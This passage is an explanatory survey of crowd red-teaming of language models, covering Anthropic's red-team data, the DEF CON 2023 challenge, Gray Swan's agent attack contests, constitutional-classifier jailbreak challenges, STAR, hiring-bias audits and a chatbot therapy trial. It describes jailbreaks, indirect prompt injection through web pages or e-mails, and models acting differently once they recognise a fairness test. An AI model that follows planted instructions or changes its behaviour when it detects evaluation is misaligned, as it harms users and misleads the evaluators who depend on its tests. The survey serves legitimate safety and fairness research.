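Some workers asked the model for instructions for making drugs or bombs, but Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that these workers knew enough to tell a working recipe from nonsense. The researchers suggested hiring specialist organisations for such subjects.

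### Who the workers were, and how Anthropic protected them

Only 115 of the 324 workers completed the survey about themselves. Of those 115, about four in five were white, one was Hispanic, none were under 25, and 106 reported no disability. Around two-thirds had a degree, compared with a third of the US population. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether different kinds of people attacked in different ways.

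The work was also very unevenly spread. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers wrote 80% of the attacks. A common measure of this is the effective number of contributors, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is the share of attacks written by worker $i$. It would be about 77 if the 50 prolific workers had split their 80% evenly and the other 250 had split the remaining 20% evenly. The real number must be lower, since the work within each group was uneven too. Ganguli and colleagues reran their analysis to allow for prolific and unusually skilled workers, and their main results held.

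The attacks were also unevenly distributed across the twelve models. The largest prompted model received 17,739, because Anthropic needed them to train the preference model. The other eleven received between 1,151 and 3,081 each.

To protect the workers' welfare, Anthropic interviewed people who had run content moderation at large technology companies and followed much of their advice. Workers saw a plain warning before they started, chose their own topics, and could avoid anything they found upsetting. The researchers also recommended breaks and walks.

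The researchers considered the reviewers' job riskier, because reviewers read harmful conversations that other people had started. Only Upwork freelancers, with whom the team had closer contact, did this job. They earned at least $20 an hour whatever their output, saw a preview of each conversation so they could skip it, and shared a chat channel with the researchers. Fifteen of them returned 49 well-being surveys. On a scale from 0 to 4, they averaged 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive", and some said the work was fun.

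This is mildly reassuring. The surveys were optional, though, and anyone who found the work unbearable could simply have left.

### 2,244 people at DEF CON

In August 2023 the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas let its visitors test language models. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Each person had 50 minutes. The organisers also brought in 220 community college students, along with others from groups that seldom get to test new technology.

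The organisers' slides, titled *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 challenges. Players could try to make the model reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong, invent a law, claim to be a licensed therapist, or produce something harmful in another language that it refused to produce in English. A player who thought a conversation had worked submitted it for judging.

Judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions (42%), though the slides give 45.39%, which doesn't match their own counts. Accepted submissions equal about 15% of all conversations. Players submitted only what they believed had worked, so the 42% depends on how readily they believed that as well as on the models. The success rates below come from ITPro Today, and the conversation counts come from the slides.

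| Challenge | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Get the model to do maths wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Get it to invent a place | 1,069 | 61% |
| Get it to misstate the law | 435 | 45% |
| Show that it overcorrects for a minority group | 191 | 40% |
| Get it to call some group less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Get it to excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

Getting a model to say something false was much easier than getting it to say something hateful. ITPro Today also reports that one famous trick failed in all 580 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put its success rate below about 0.5%.

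Ordinary phrasing worked better. One player asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot explained the effect of Qatar's high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a significant iron producer. Anyone who had misremembered this fact could have asked the same question and become more confident in the mistake.

The organisers reached the same conclusion from the wider data in their transparency report. According to the report's summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful strategies were hard to tell from ordinary prompting. Speaking with authority about a subject could be enough to make a model agree with a mistake. Users can also unintentionally steer a model towards what they want to hear by telling it about their preferences and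 circumstances, much as a hacker would to manipulate someone. The models did not escalate hostile exchanges, however. They mostly matched the user's tone, and in a few cases calmed the exchange.

These findings are useful because people who were trying to break the models ended up describing what innocent users do. They don't give a failure rate in ordinary use, because nobody knows how often real users ask questions like the one about Qatari iron. The data also can't be linked to any product, because the published conversations don't identify the company, and some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied models with extra safeguards.

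Grading was also difficult. *Generative Red Team Recap*, a retrospective by AI Village, which hosted the event, describes a rehearsal at Howard University where one organiser couldn't grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background. He concluded that one person could sort the submissions but that several people were needed to decide the final grades.

The rehearsals had also made the organisers worry about upsetting the players. In one, a model generated a detailed story about a child kidnapping after someone had merely typed the ages of their kids. For DEF CON, the organisers avoided the most distressing subjects and dropped image generators, whose output they thought would affect people more strongly than text. They kept a therapist on call, but nobody asked for one.

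CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* explains that a follow-up in 2024 required stronger evidence than a single bad reply. Players had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad reply, and that the reply seriously violated the model card (the developer's published description of the model). In effect, the organisers asked for an estimate of the elicitation probability, which makes a report far more useful to whoever has to fix the problem but takes longer to prepare.

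### A month of attacks on agents

By 2025, testers were attacking models that could take actions as well as produce text. Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a public competition from 8 March to 6 April that year. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. The models acted as agents with simulated tools, so a successful attack might make one disclose a patient's records or buy something it shouldn't, without harming real people.

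More than 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. The competition's published success rate is higher, at 12.7%, because the researchers divided successes by sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. The rate was 5.7% when people attacked through the chat and 27.1% when they used indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an e-mail. The agent's user may have no part in such an attack.

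Software judged the attempts first, and government experts handled appeals. Players had good reason to appeal when the software wrongly rejected an attack, but nobody gained by appealing when it wrongly accepted one, so some false successes probably got through. The researchers applied a stricter automated judge before they built a benchmark from the results.

The benchmark contains 4,700 of the competition's attacks. With one try per target behaviour, the 19 tested models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with ten tries most models approached 100%. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the competition. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer. Because the attacks had all succeeded before, the percentages measure how often models fail against the best work of a large crowd, not how often they fail with an average user.

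Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a successor that used indirect attacks only.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |

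The two success rates per attempt are nearly the same, but agents may still have improved between the contests, because the models and scenarios differed and the second contest used only the kind of attack that had worked best in the first. Either way, people were still finding attacks that worked. Ahmad and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and on none of the closed models. They gave each laboratory the attacks on its own models.

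Gray Swan has since made the contest a regular event, so it can test each new generation of models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists a round in late 2025 and further rounds up to August 2026, and describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in production software.

### Invited testers and an open crowd

Anthropic has had both an invited group and members of the public test its constitutional classifiers, programs that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs against a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Both groups mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets the chatbot to answer all the forbidden questions.

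In the invited programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none found a universal jailbreak. The public demonstration in February 2025 lasted about a week and drew 339 people, who spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

The invited group attacked a prototype that also refused many harmless requests, while the public attacked a later version that Anthropic had made more practical to use. The questions differed too, so the results don't show that the open crowd was better at this. The total effort was fairly similar, at about 16 hours per invited tester and 11 per member of the public. Anthropic would have had to give both groups the same version to separate the effect of the crowd from that of the system. The invited group's clean result applies only to the prototype.

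### Does a bigger crowd cover more?

The argument for large crowds is that people differ in what they know and what they find offensive, so each new tester should try something the others haven't.

How much a new tester adds depends on what the organisers allow. In the 2025 competition, the researchers wrote 44 scenarios and players tried them on 22 models. The players searched these scenarios very thoroughly, making an average of nearly 1,900 attempts on each of the 968 combinations of scenario and model. Another thousand players would have made the search more thorough but would not have added any scenarios.

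Money and points also influence what testers try. Mechanical Turk workers earned the same for a lazy conversation as for an inventive one, and some of Anthropic's workers used a template, asking for insult after insult and changing only the target and the first letter. At DEF CON, the hidden credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, compared with 191 for the challenge on overcorrection. The 2025 competition offered $171,800 in prizes, partly for the total number of successes, which rewards reusing whatever works. It also offered prizes for being the first to break something, which should spread testers across more targets.

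What gets tested also depends on who attends. DEF CON attracts hackers, and even with the invited students, only 414 of its conversations were about harm in languages other than English. Testing other languages takes events organised for that purpose. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes one that Singapore's government ran in late 2024, where people from nine Asian countries tested models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. The 2026 edition had just over 80 participants from 14 countries, far fewer than DEF CON, but it reached people whom DEF CON mostly didn't.

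The 324 people who made nearly 39,000 attempts to attack Anthropic's models still missed some kinds of attack. The models had learned partly from Python code, but Ganguli and colleagues found no attack that asked for a harmful program. A few Anthropic staff who tested the models informally also found a type of successful attack that was missing from the published collection.

The best evidence on coverage comes from a comparison with real complaints. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), written mostly at Google DeepMind, compared similar numbers of conversations from Anthropic's collection, DEF CON, its own exercise, and real users who had flagged a reply by a Google system as undesirable. Software grouped the conversations into 20 topics, which reviewers then named. The percentages here are calculated from the paper's counts.

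| Topic | Flagged by real users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 2% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 4% | 14% |

Advice was the most common subject of real complaints, but all three red teams almost ignored it. Anthropic's workers put a fifth of their effort into requests for help with malicious acts, which hardly appear in the complaints.

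The complaints are an imperfect measure. Someone who gets help with a crime won't report it, and someone who gets bad medical advice may never find out that it was bad. A flagged reply may also have been merely useless. Some of the gap arose because testers in Weidinger and colleagues' exercise couldn't upload files and real users could. But these limitations can't easily explain a factor of more than 20 on the most common topic, and adding more testers with the same instructions would probably not have closed the gap.

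### What a majority vote loses

Crowds can also do the grading, usually by majority vote, and a bigger crowd can make the results worse.

Take an invented reply that 90% of the people it insults would call harmful, but only 20% of everyone else. If the insulted group makes up a tenth of the raters, a rater picked at random objects with probability

$$0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.2=0.27$$

A panel of three random raters will then vote the reply harmful 18% of the time, and a panel of 25 will do so less than 1% of the time. The larger panel flags it less often because more votes give a more precise measure of what most people think, and most people didn't notice the insult. A panel of three raters from the insulted group would vote it harmful 97% of the time.

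Raters sometimes disagree because one of them has misread the instructions or made a mistake, and a majority vote is a decent way to deal with that. It fails when the minority knows something the others don't.

### STAR: telling the crowd where to look

Weidinger and colleagues designed STAR to address both problems. In January 2024 they had 227 people hold 8,360 conversations with a Google model, giving each tester a specific assignment instead of an open invitation. Software generated the assignment from up to five parts: a rule to make the model break, how aggressive to be, what kind of use to imitate (such as looking something up or entertainment), a topic the tester chose, and in some cases a demographic group to target. The researchers could therefore see which combinations had too few conversations.

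The researchers also matched graders to the subject. Medical professionals graded medical conversations, fact-checkers graded those about public affairs, and members of a group graded most of the conversations attacking that group. Two people graded each conversation on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were two or more points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave their own rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings.

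Matched graders, who belonged to the targeted group, judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with about 41% for other graders. They more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. For the rule on stereotypes, the gap was small and could be due to chance. The size of the overall gap is uncertain because the combined rate for other graders is 38% or 39% in the paper's tables but 30% in its text, compared with 45% for matched graders.

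Matching attackers to the group they targeted did not help in the same way. Success rates did not differ significantly between testers who tried to provoke harmful replies about their own group and those who targeted another group. This suggests that personal experience matters more for recognising harmful replies than for provoking them.

Because the assignments combined race with gender, the researchers could also look for failures specific to a combination. Neither race nor gender alone significantly affected how often the model produced hate or stereotypes, but some combinations did. The model produced them more often for women of colour than for white men. Testing race and gender separately would have missed this difference. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

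Weidinger and colleagues say that STAR covers its ground at least as broadly as open-ended testing, but their own counts support a narrower claim, that researchers can direct which topics STAR's testers concentrate on. The three largest topics account for 56% of STAR's conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's, so STAR was, if anything, the most concentrated. Its testers focused on race, gender and medicine because the researchers had asked them to, whereas Anthropic's workers and the DEF CON players drifted to their favourite subjects on their own.

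This control only helps with harms that someone thought to include in the instructions. STAR's instructions didn't ask for bad everyday advice, and its testers produced very little of it. The exercise was in English, with participants living in the United States, and the researchers still couldn't recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they had planned. A developer could add advice, other languages or age to the list of assignments, but testers can only keep so many instructions in mind, and Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five.

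## Testing for bias in hiring decisions

STAR's graders could read a conversation and decide whether the model had written something hateful. This doesn't work for a model that screens job applications, because a rejection can be unfair without containing an offensive word. Each decision can look reasonable on its own while the decisions as a whole favor one group over another.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the same résumé under two names for an IT job at Meta. The model recommended interviewing Tamika Williams, whose government experience it called transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military. Someone who read only one reply would have no reason to complain. The pair alone proves little, though, because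 the model might also have reached different decisions on two identical applications.

Employers already use software to screen applicants. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of such tools, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

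Shieh and Monroe-White (2025), in *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, reviewed ten sets of tests that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had published with their models. Of the 23 evaluations of social bias, 17 assumed a hostile user or started from openly harmful text. Those 17 would not cover a user who politely asks for a story about a star student helping a struggling one. In one such story, John was the star and Maria, who had just moved from Mexico, was struggling.

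Offensiveness scores also miss much of how models portray different groups. Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, had seven open models complete questions about 171 groups of people. Six wrote at most 12 toxic replies each, out of about 2,000, so they looked almost equally safe. But a classifier that rated how favourably the replies portrayed each group scored those six from 22 to 41.

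### The paired test

Testers can find unequal treatment by sending the same application under names that signal different groups and comparing the decisions. DeepMind used software to make a similar comparison, looking for groups that drew more offensive replies from Gopher.

Economists developed the method to study human employers. In the best-known early experiment, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Gao and colleagues report that résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies found a gap of 1.6 points.

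Since the qualifications are identical, a difference in decisions comes from either the names or chance. But an employer or a model may infer social class or foreign birth from a name, as well as race and gender, and the test can't separate the effects of these inferences.

### How many applications?

Suppose that a model recommends interviews for 50% of one group and 52% of another. A tester usually wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, and 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two interview rates, the number of applications needed in each group is roughly

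$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For rates of 50% and 52%, the formula gives about 9,800 applications per group.

| Interview rates | Gap | Applications needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 51% | 1 point | 39,000 |
| 50% and 52% | 2 points | 9,800 |
| 50% and 55% | 5 points | 1,600 |
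| 50% and 60% | 10 points | 380 |
| 50% and 70% | 20 points | 90 |

With 100 applications per group, a tester can detect only gaps in interview rates of about 20 percentage points or more. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many applications. A gap of two points is still worth finding, because a model that screens a million applicants from each group would give one group 20,000 more interviews than the other.

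The formula treats the two groups as unrelated samples. A paired test can use far fewer applications, because most pairs get the same decision twice and only the others provide information about the gap. If $d$ is the share of pairs with different decisions and $g$ is the gap, the tester needs about $7.84\,d/g^2$ pairs. In a test by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo decided differently on 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, about 1,100 pairs are enough to detect a two-point gap. If the two decisions in a pair were like two independent coin tosses, $d$ would be 50% and the tester would again need 9,800 pairs.

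Reusing a few résumés makes a test less precise than its number of pairs suggests. Suppose a tester sends each of 12 résumés under 100 pairs of names, 1,200 pairs in all. If a model favours one group on a nurse's résumé but not on an accountant's, the 100 pairs built on the nurse's résumé partly repeat each other. The usual correction divides the number of pairs by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of pairs per résumé and $\rho$ is the correlation between gaps in how the model treats the two names on the same résumé. With $\rho$ at 0.1, the 1,200 pairs provide about as much information as 110 independent pairs. The tester needs more résumés, because adding names to the same 12 would barely help.

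### Adding a company to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks suspected that earlier audits had made the task too simple. Some of these audits had found that telling the model not to discriminate was enough to remove race and gender gaps.

The tests covered eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude. Most of the tests used 111 real IT résumés, each in four versions with names and pronouns that signalled a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. The model decided whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also contained one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a one-line legal reminder to a short essay on fairness.

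In the plain version of the test, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then kept the warnings but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. The figures here are averages over the four warnings, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Racial gap, plain prompt | Racial gap with Meta's details | Share interviewed, plain | Share interviewed with Meta's details |
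|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 54% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |

Positive numbers are percentage points in favour of Black candidates. The gender gaps were mostly smaller and favoured women. The direction was the same with details from General Motors and the software company Palantir. The gaps stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's page, which had seemed a likely cause.

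Selectivity may partly explain the gaps, as the last two columns suggest. A model that interviews 90% of candidates has few borderline cases in which a name could change the decision. All seven models became more selective when the prompt described a company, and the two that still interviewed at least 80% of candidates had the smallest gaps. But selectivity can't fully explain the gaps, because GPT-4o already rejected a quarter of the candidates in the plain test and showed almost no gap there.

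Other changes to the prompt also affected the gaps. When Karvonen and Marks asked for brief reasoning before the decision, the gaps in prompts with Meta's details shrank. The researchers describe these gaps as unmeasurable, although GPT-4o's still averaged almost 4 points. Telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates produced gaps of 5 to 8 points. The plain test alone would not have revealed these effects.

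Reading the models' reasoning didn't help either. In 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, none of the explanations mentioned those traits. Removing names may not be enough, because the gaps also appeared when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network. Mistral Small favoured candidates linked to two historically Black universities by about 8 points over candidates linked to two mostly White ones. The universities may also differ in prestige, so race is not the only possible cause.

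Prompting had failed, so Karvonen and Marks changed the open models' internal calculations. They compared the numbers that a model computes while reading about Black and White people, and used the average difference to define a direction $u$ that represents race. They did the same for gender. As the model read a résumé, they replaced each internal state $v$ with

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. Every candidate then has the same neutral value along that direction. The average gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting tested. Three of the four open models lost about one point or less on a general knowledge test, while Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. An employer can do this only with a model whose parameters it can access.

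For most models, the researchers had 222 applications per racial group for each of the four prompts. By the unpaired formula, this is enough to detect a gap of about 13 points, and pairing makes smaller gaps detectable. A fairly small study could find the bias because realistic prompts made the bias large. The prompts were still simpler than real hiring, since they mostly lacked a detailed job description. The real résumés were also all from IT.

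### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues ran a much larger audit. They made four pairs of invented candidates for each of 6,006 real US job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in their names, one signalling a Black person and the other a White person. Each of 14 models judged all 24,024 pairs, answering only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. Another version of the test, run on 13 of the models, compared men with women.

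| Model | Released | Racial gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 for White candidates | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | No clear gap | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 for Black candidates | 1.85 for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 for Black candidates | 0.84 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
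| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 for Black candidates | 0.67 for women |

None of the 13 models released since 2024 clearly favoured White candidates. Nine favoured Black candidates, though two of those gaps could be due to chance after correcting for the number of models. Because the four pairs for each posting are not independent, the researchers also repeated the analysis with whole postings as the unit, and the results hardly changed.

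Karvonen and Marks's study was too small to measure most of these gaps. The two audits still agree on the direction of the gaps for recent models. The gaps are smaller in the larger audit, probably because its prompt gave the company's name and location but didn't describe its culture or tell the model to be selective.

### Why audits disagree about direction

Gao and colleagues think that developers' training against bias overshot in 2024 and has since become more accurate. This fits their OpenAI results, but they tested only one model from 2023, and they didn't examine how any of the companies trained its models.

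Differences between models can't explain every disagreement between audits. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found none. Even a very large sample doesn't guarantee a result that other audits will match. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit with 750,000 prompts that found a preference for White female names, and another in which Black women received the least favourable advice.

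Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the bias a model shows depends on the form of the question. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating aid requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking the requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 prompts to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings.

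None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a clear difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The racial gap in interview decisions was 0.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by about 0.11 places, which was at least as large as any effect of race on the rankings.

These results are good evidence against large gaps in the conditions tested. Those conditions were narrow, because each of the three fields had only 12 base applications and the prompts were minimal. Minimal prompts were also the condition in which Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias.

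Vohra and Ravikiran also examined *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They put the same application under four names in one request and later asked the models what the request was for. The models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and they ranked the four candidates equal every time. They also ranked candidates equal every time when only a hobby differed, so the ties may have been a sensible response to identical applications. Either way, the ties don't show how the models would choose between real people. When the researchers mixed applications of different quality, the models volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time.

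### When the test changes the verdict

*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could run a respectable test and still choose the more biased model. In the first experiment, five small models summarised résumés for a hiring manager. The researchers generated 250 résumés for a social worker and gave each one a White, a Black, an Asian and a Hispanic name in turn. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, a common measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference version.

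Every model's ROUGE scores were nearly equal across the four groups, and Llama-2-7B had the highest average, so a developer might well have picked it. But when another language model played the hiring manager, Llama-2-7B's summaries led to interviews for White candidates about 5 points more often than for Black or Hispanic ones. The largest gap for Gemma-2-2B was under 2 points. ROUGE measured word overlap, so it missed differences in tone, length and the qualities the summaries mentioned.

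A five-point gap is only 12 or 13 of the 250 résumés, so its exact size is uncertain. A simulated manager also may not decide as a person would. The experiment still shows that equal quality scores don't guarantee equal decisions.

Their second experiment reused DeepMind's method of generating questions with a blank for the group's name. Seven models wrote 1,000 questions each, and the researchers used them to compare four chatbots' replies about women. Across all the questions, Llama3-8B looked the most prone to toxic replies, but it looked the least prone when only Mistral-7B's questions were counted. A company that used only Mistral-7B to write its questions would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion, even without cheating.

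The researchers also found that Gemma-2-9B looked safer than the smaller Gemma-2-2B when the hostile question was asked on its own, but less safe when ordinary exchanges about maths or health came first.

A setting that users can change had a similar effect in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. The setting, called "guidance scale", controls how closely the generator keeps to the prompt and to familiar kinds of image. At a setting of 3, a classifier scored pictures of White, Black, Asian and Latina women similarly for sexualised content. From 7 upwards, the scores for Latina women were far higher than the rest, a difference that a developer who tested only at 3 would have missed.

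Zollo and colleagues want testers to use several methods and to publish their prompts and code. This would also make it harder for a company to run several tests and report only the most favorable result.

### What more applications can't fix

A larger sample reduces random error, so testers can detect small gaps and compare many groups at once. If the additional résumés are really different, it also shows whether a gap extends beyond a few occupations.

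A larger sample can't correct a test of the wrong situation. If Karvonen and Marks had sent a million résumés with their plain prompt, they would have measured a gap near zero very precisely but learned little about the gap at a selective employer that describes its culture in its prompt. Testers can fix this error by using realistic prompts, the employer's actual acceptance rate and the settings of the finished product. They must also measure the decision that matters, which ROUGE did not.

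Some mistakes can be found without a larger or more realistic study. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's extra tests, rewording the instructions seemed to reverse the racial gap, with a difference of 0.32 rating points. The researchers then noticed that Black and White names had appeared on different applications. More data with the same flaw would only have made the false result look more certain, but when they compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

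Testers can check their methods by planting a bias of known size in the data. Vohra and Ravikiran planted a gap of 0.50 places in their triage rankings and recovered 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. Without such a check, a reader can't tell whether a result of "no bias" comes from a fair model or an insensitive test.

### Twenty people who knew the stereotype

Whoever designs a paired test must also choose which groups to compare. Most of these audits used American names to signal race and gender. In South Korea, employers and others often look down on graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, and a common word for these universities, *jibangdae*, is an insult. An audit that varies only names would miss this bias, because a name doesn't show where an applicant studied.

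Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 students and graduates of less prestigious universities to red-team language models. Outsiders can easily overlook prejudice against this group because it resembles a fair judgement of merit. When a chatbot advises an employer to prefer graduates of famous universities, the advice may seem sensible, but family income and where people grow up also affect who gets into those universities.

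The participants drew on their own experience of discrimination to find ways to elicit the bias and to recognise it in the replies. A developer can't get this knowledge by sending more résumés. Once the participants have described the prejudice, someone else can run a paired test for it by changing the university on thousands of otherwise identical applications.

Participants reported that the work caused stress and negative thoughts about their own group, although they also felt more capable and enjoyed protecting others from harmful AI. Kim and colleagues measured mood, self-esteem and awareness of stigma before and after the task. Each session lasted two to two and a half hours and paid $38.

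The researchers also tried to keep out people whom the task might hurt badly. Of 117 volunteers, they excluded seven who reported symptoms associated with trauma, and gave them information about counselling. This precaution was sensible, but it means the study probably understates the distress that an open invitation would cause.

The study can't show how common either the bias or the distress is, because its participants were 20 volunteers from two online communities. Even if none of them had suffered lasting harm, the true rate among similar people could still be as high as 14%. Because all 20 belonged to the stigmatised group, the study also can't show whether they found more than outsiders would have. In STAR, people who attacked their own group succeeded about as often as everyone else. A developer would need to give a second group of testers the same task and models to find out whether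 that also holds for a prejudice that outsiders barely notice.

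## Mental-health chatbots: a trial watched by staff and audits at scale

Kim and colleagues excluded volunteers whom their task might have harmed, and researchers who test therapy chatbots have to do much the same. But the people they exclude, such as those with psychosis, are often the ones a bad reply could harm most.

The best-known trial of this kind tested Therabot, a smartphone app from a Dartmouth College laboratory. Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), it was the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot that uses generative AI to compose its own replies.

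### 106 people with a chatbot, 104 on a waiting list

The researchers recruited 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety, or who had or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave 106 access to Therabot and put 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks. They could keep using it for another four weeks without the prompts.

Among Therabot users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51%. Anxiety symptoms fell by 31% in the anxiety group, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in the eating-disorder group. These figures probably overstate the chatbot's effect, because people often join a trial when they feel at their worst and some would have improved anyway. Better evidence is that Therabot users in all three groups improved significantly more than people on the waiting list.

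*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary by the Dartmouth research centre C4TBH, reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts. Staff also corrected the chatbot 13 times for inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Clinicians supervised all of its replies, according to the review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*. The app also displayed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line when it detected talk of suicide.

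About 95% of the 106 users wrote to Therabot, sending an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in all. If Therabot replied once to each message, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. In tests of earlier versions, up to 10% of replies had not followed good therapeutic practice. Therabot may have improved a lot since then, but the two rates also measure different things, since a reply can be mediocre therapy without being bad enough for staff to correct.

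### What supervision made possible

The staff protected participants. Heinz, who is also a psychiatrist, said the trial had shown that a study team must be ready to intervene, possibly at once, if a patient is in danger or the software responds badly. Researchers could hardly have run the trial ethically without such a team.

Heinz and colleagues also measured participants' health, asking about their symptoms before and after the trial with questionnaires that clinicians already use. A red team can only judge whether a reply looks harmful or helpful, and a reply that looks helpful may do nothing for the person who receives it.

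Because the trial assigned access to Therabot at random, the researchers could also attribute the extra improvement to that access. None of the red-teaming exercises described so far could support such a causal claim about users' health.

The claim, though, is about the chatbot combined with daily prompts and a team of clinicians who stepped in when something went wrong. People on the waiting list got none of these, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of the attention or of people's expectation that treatment would help. C4TBH recommends that the next trial give the control group some other activity and compare Therabot with a similar amount of in-person therapy.

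### The harm that staff prevented

When a clinician corrects a dangerous reply, nobody finds out what the patient would have done without the correction. A low injury count in a supervised trial may therefore reflect a safe chatbot, attentive staff, or both.

Suppose that without staff a share $h$ of users would come to serious harm, and that staff prevent a fraction $a$ of these cases. The trial then observes harm at a rate of

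$$h_{\text{observed}}=(1-a)\,h$$

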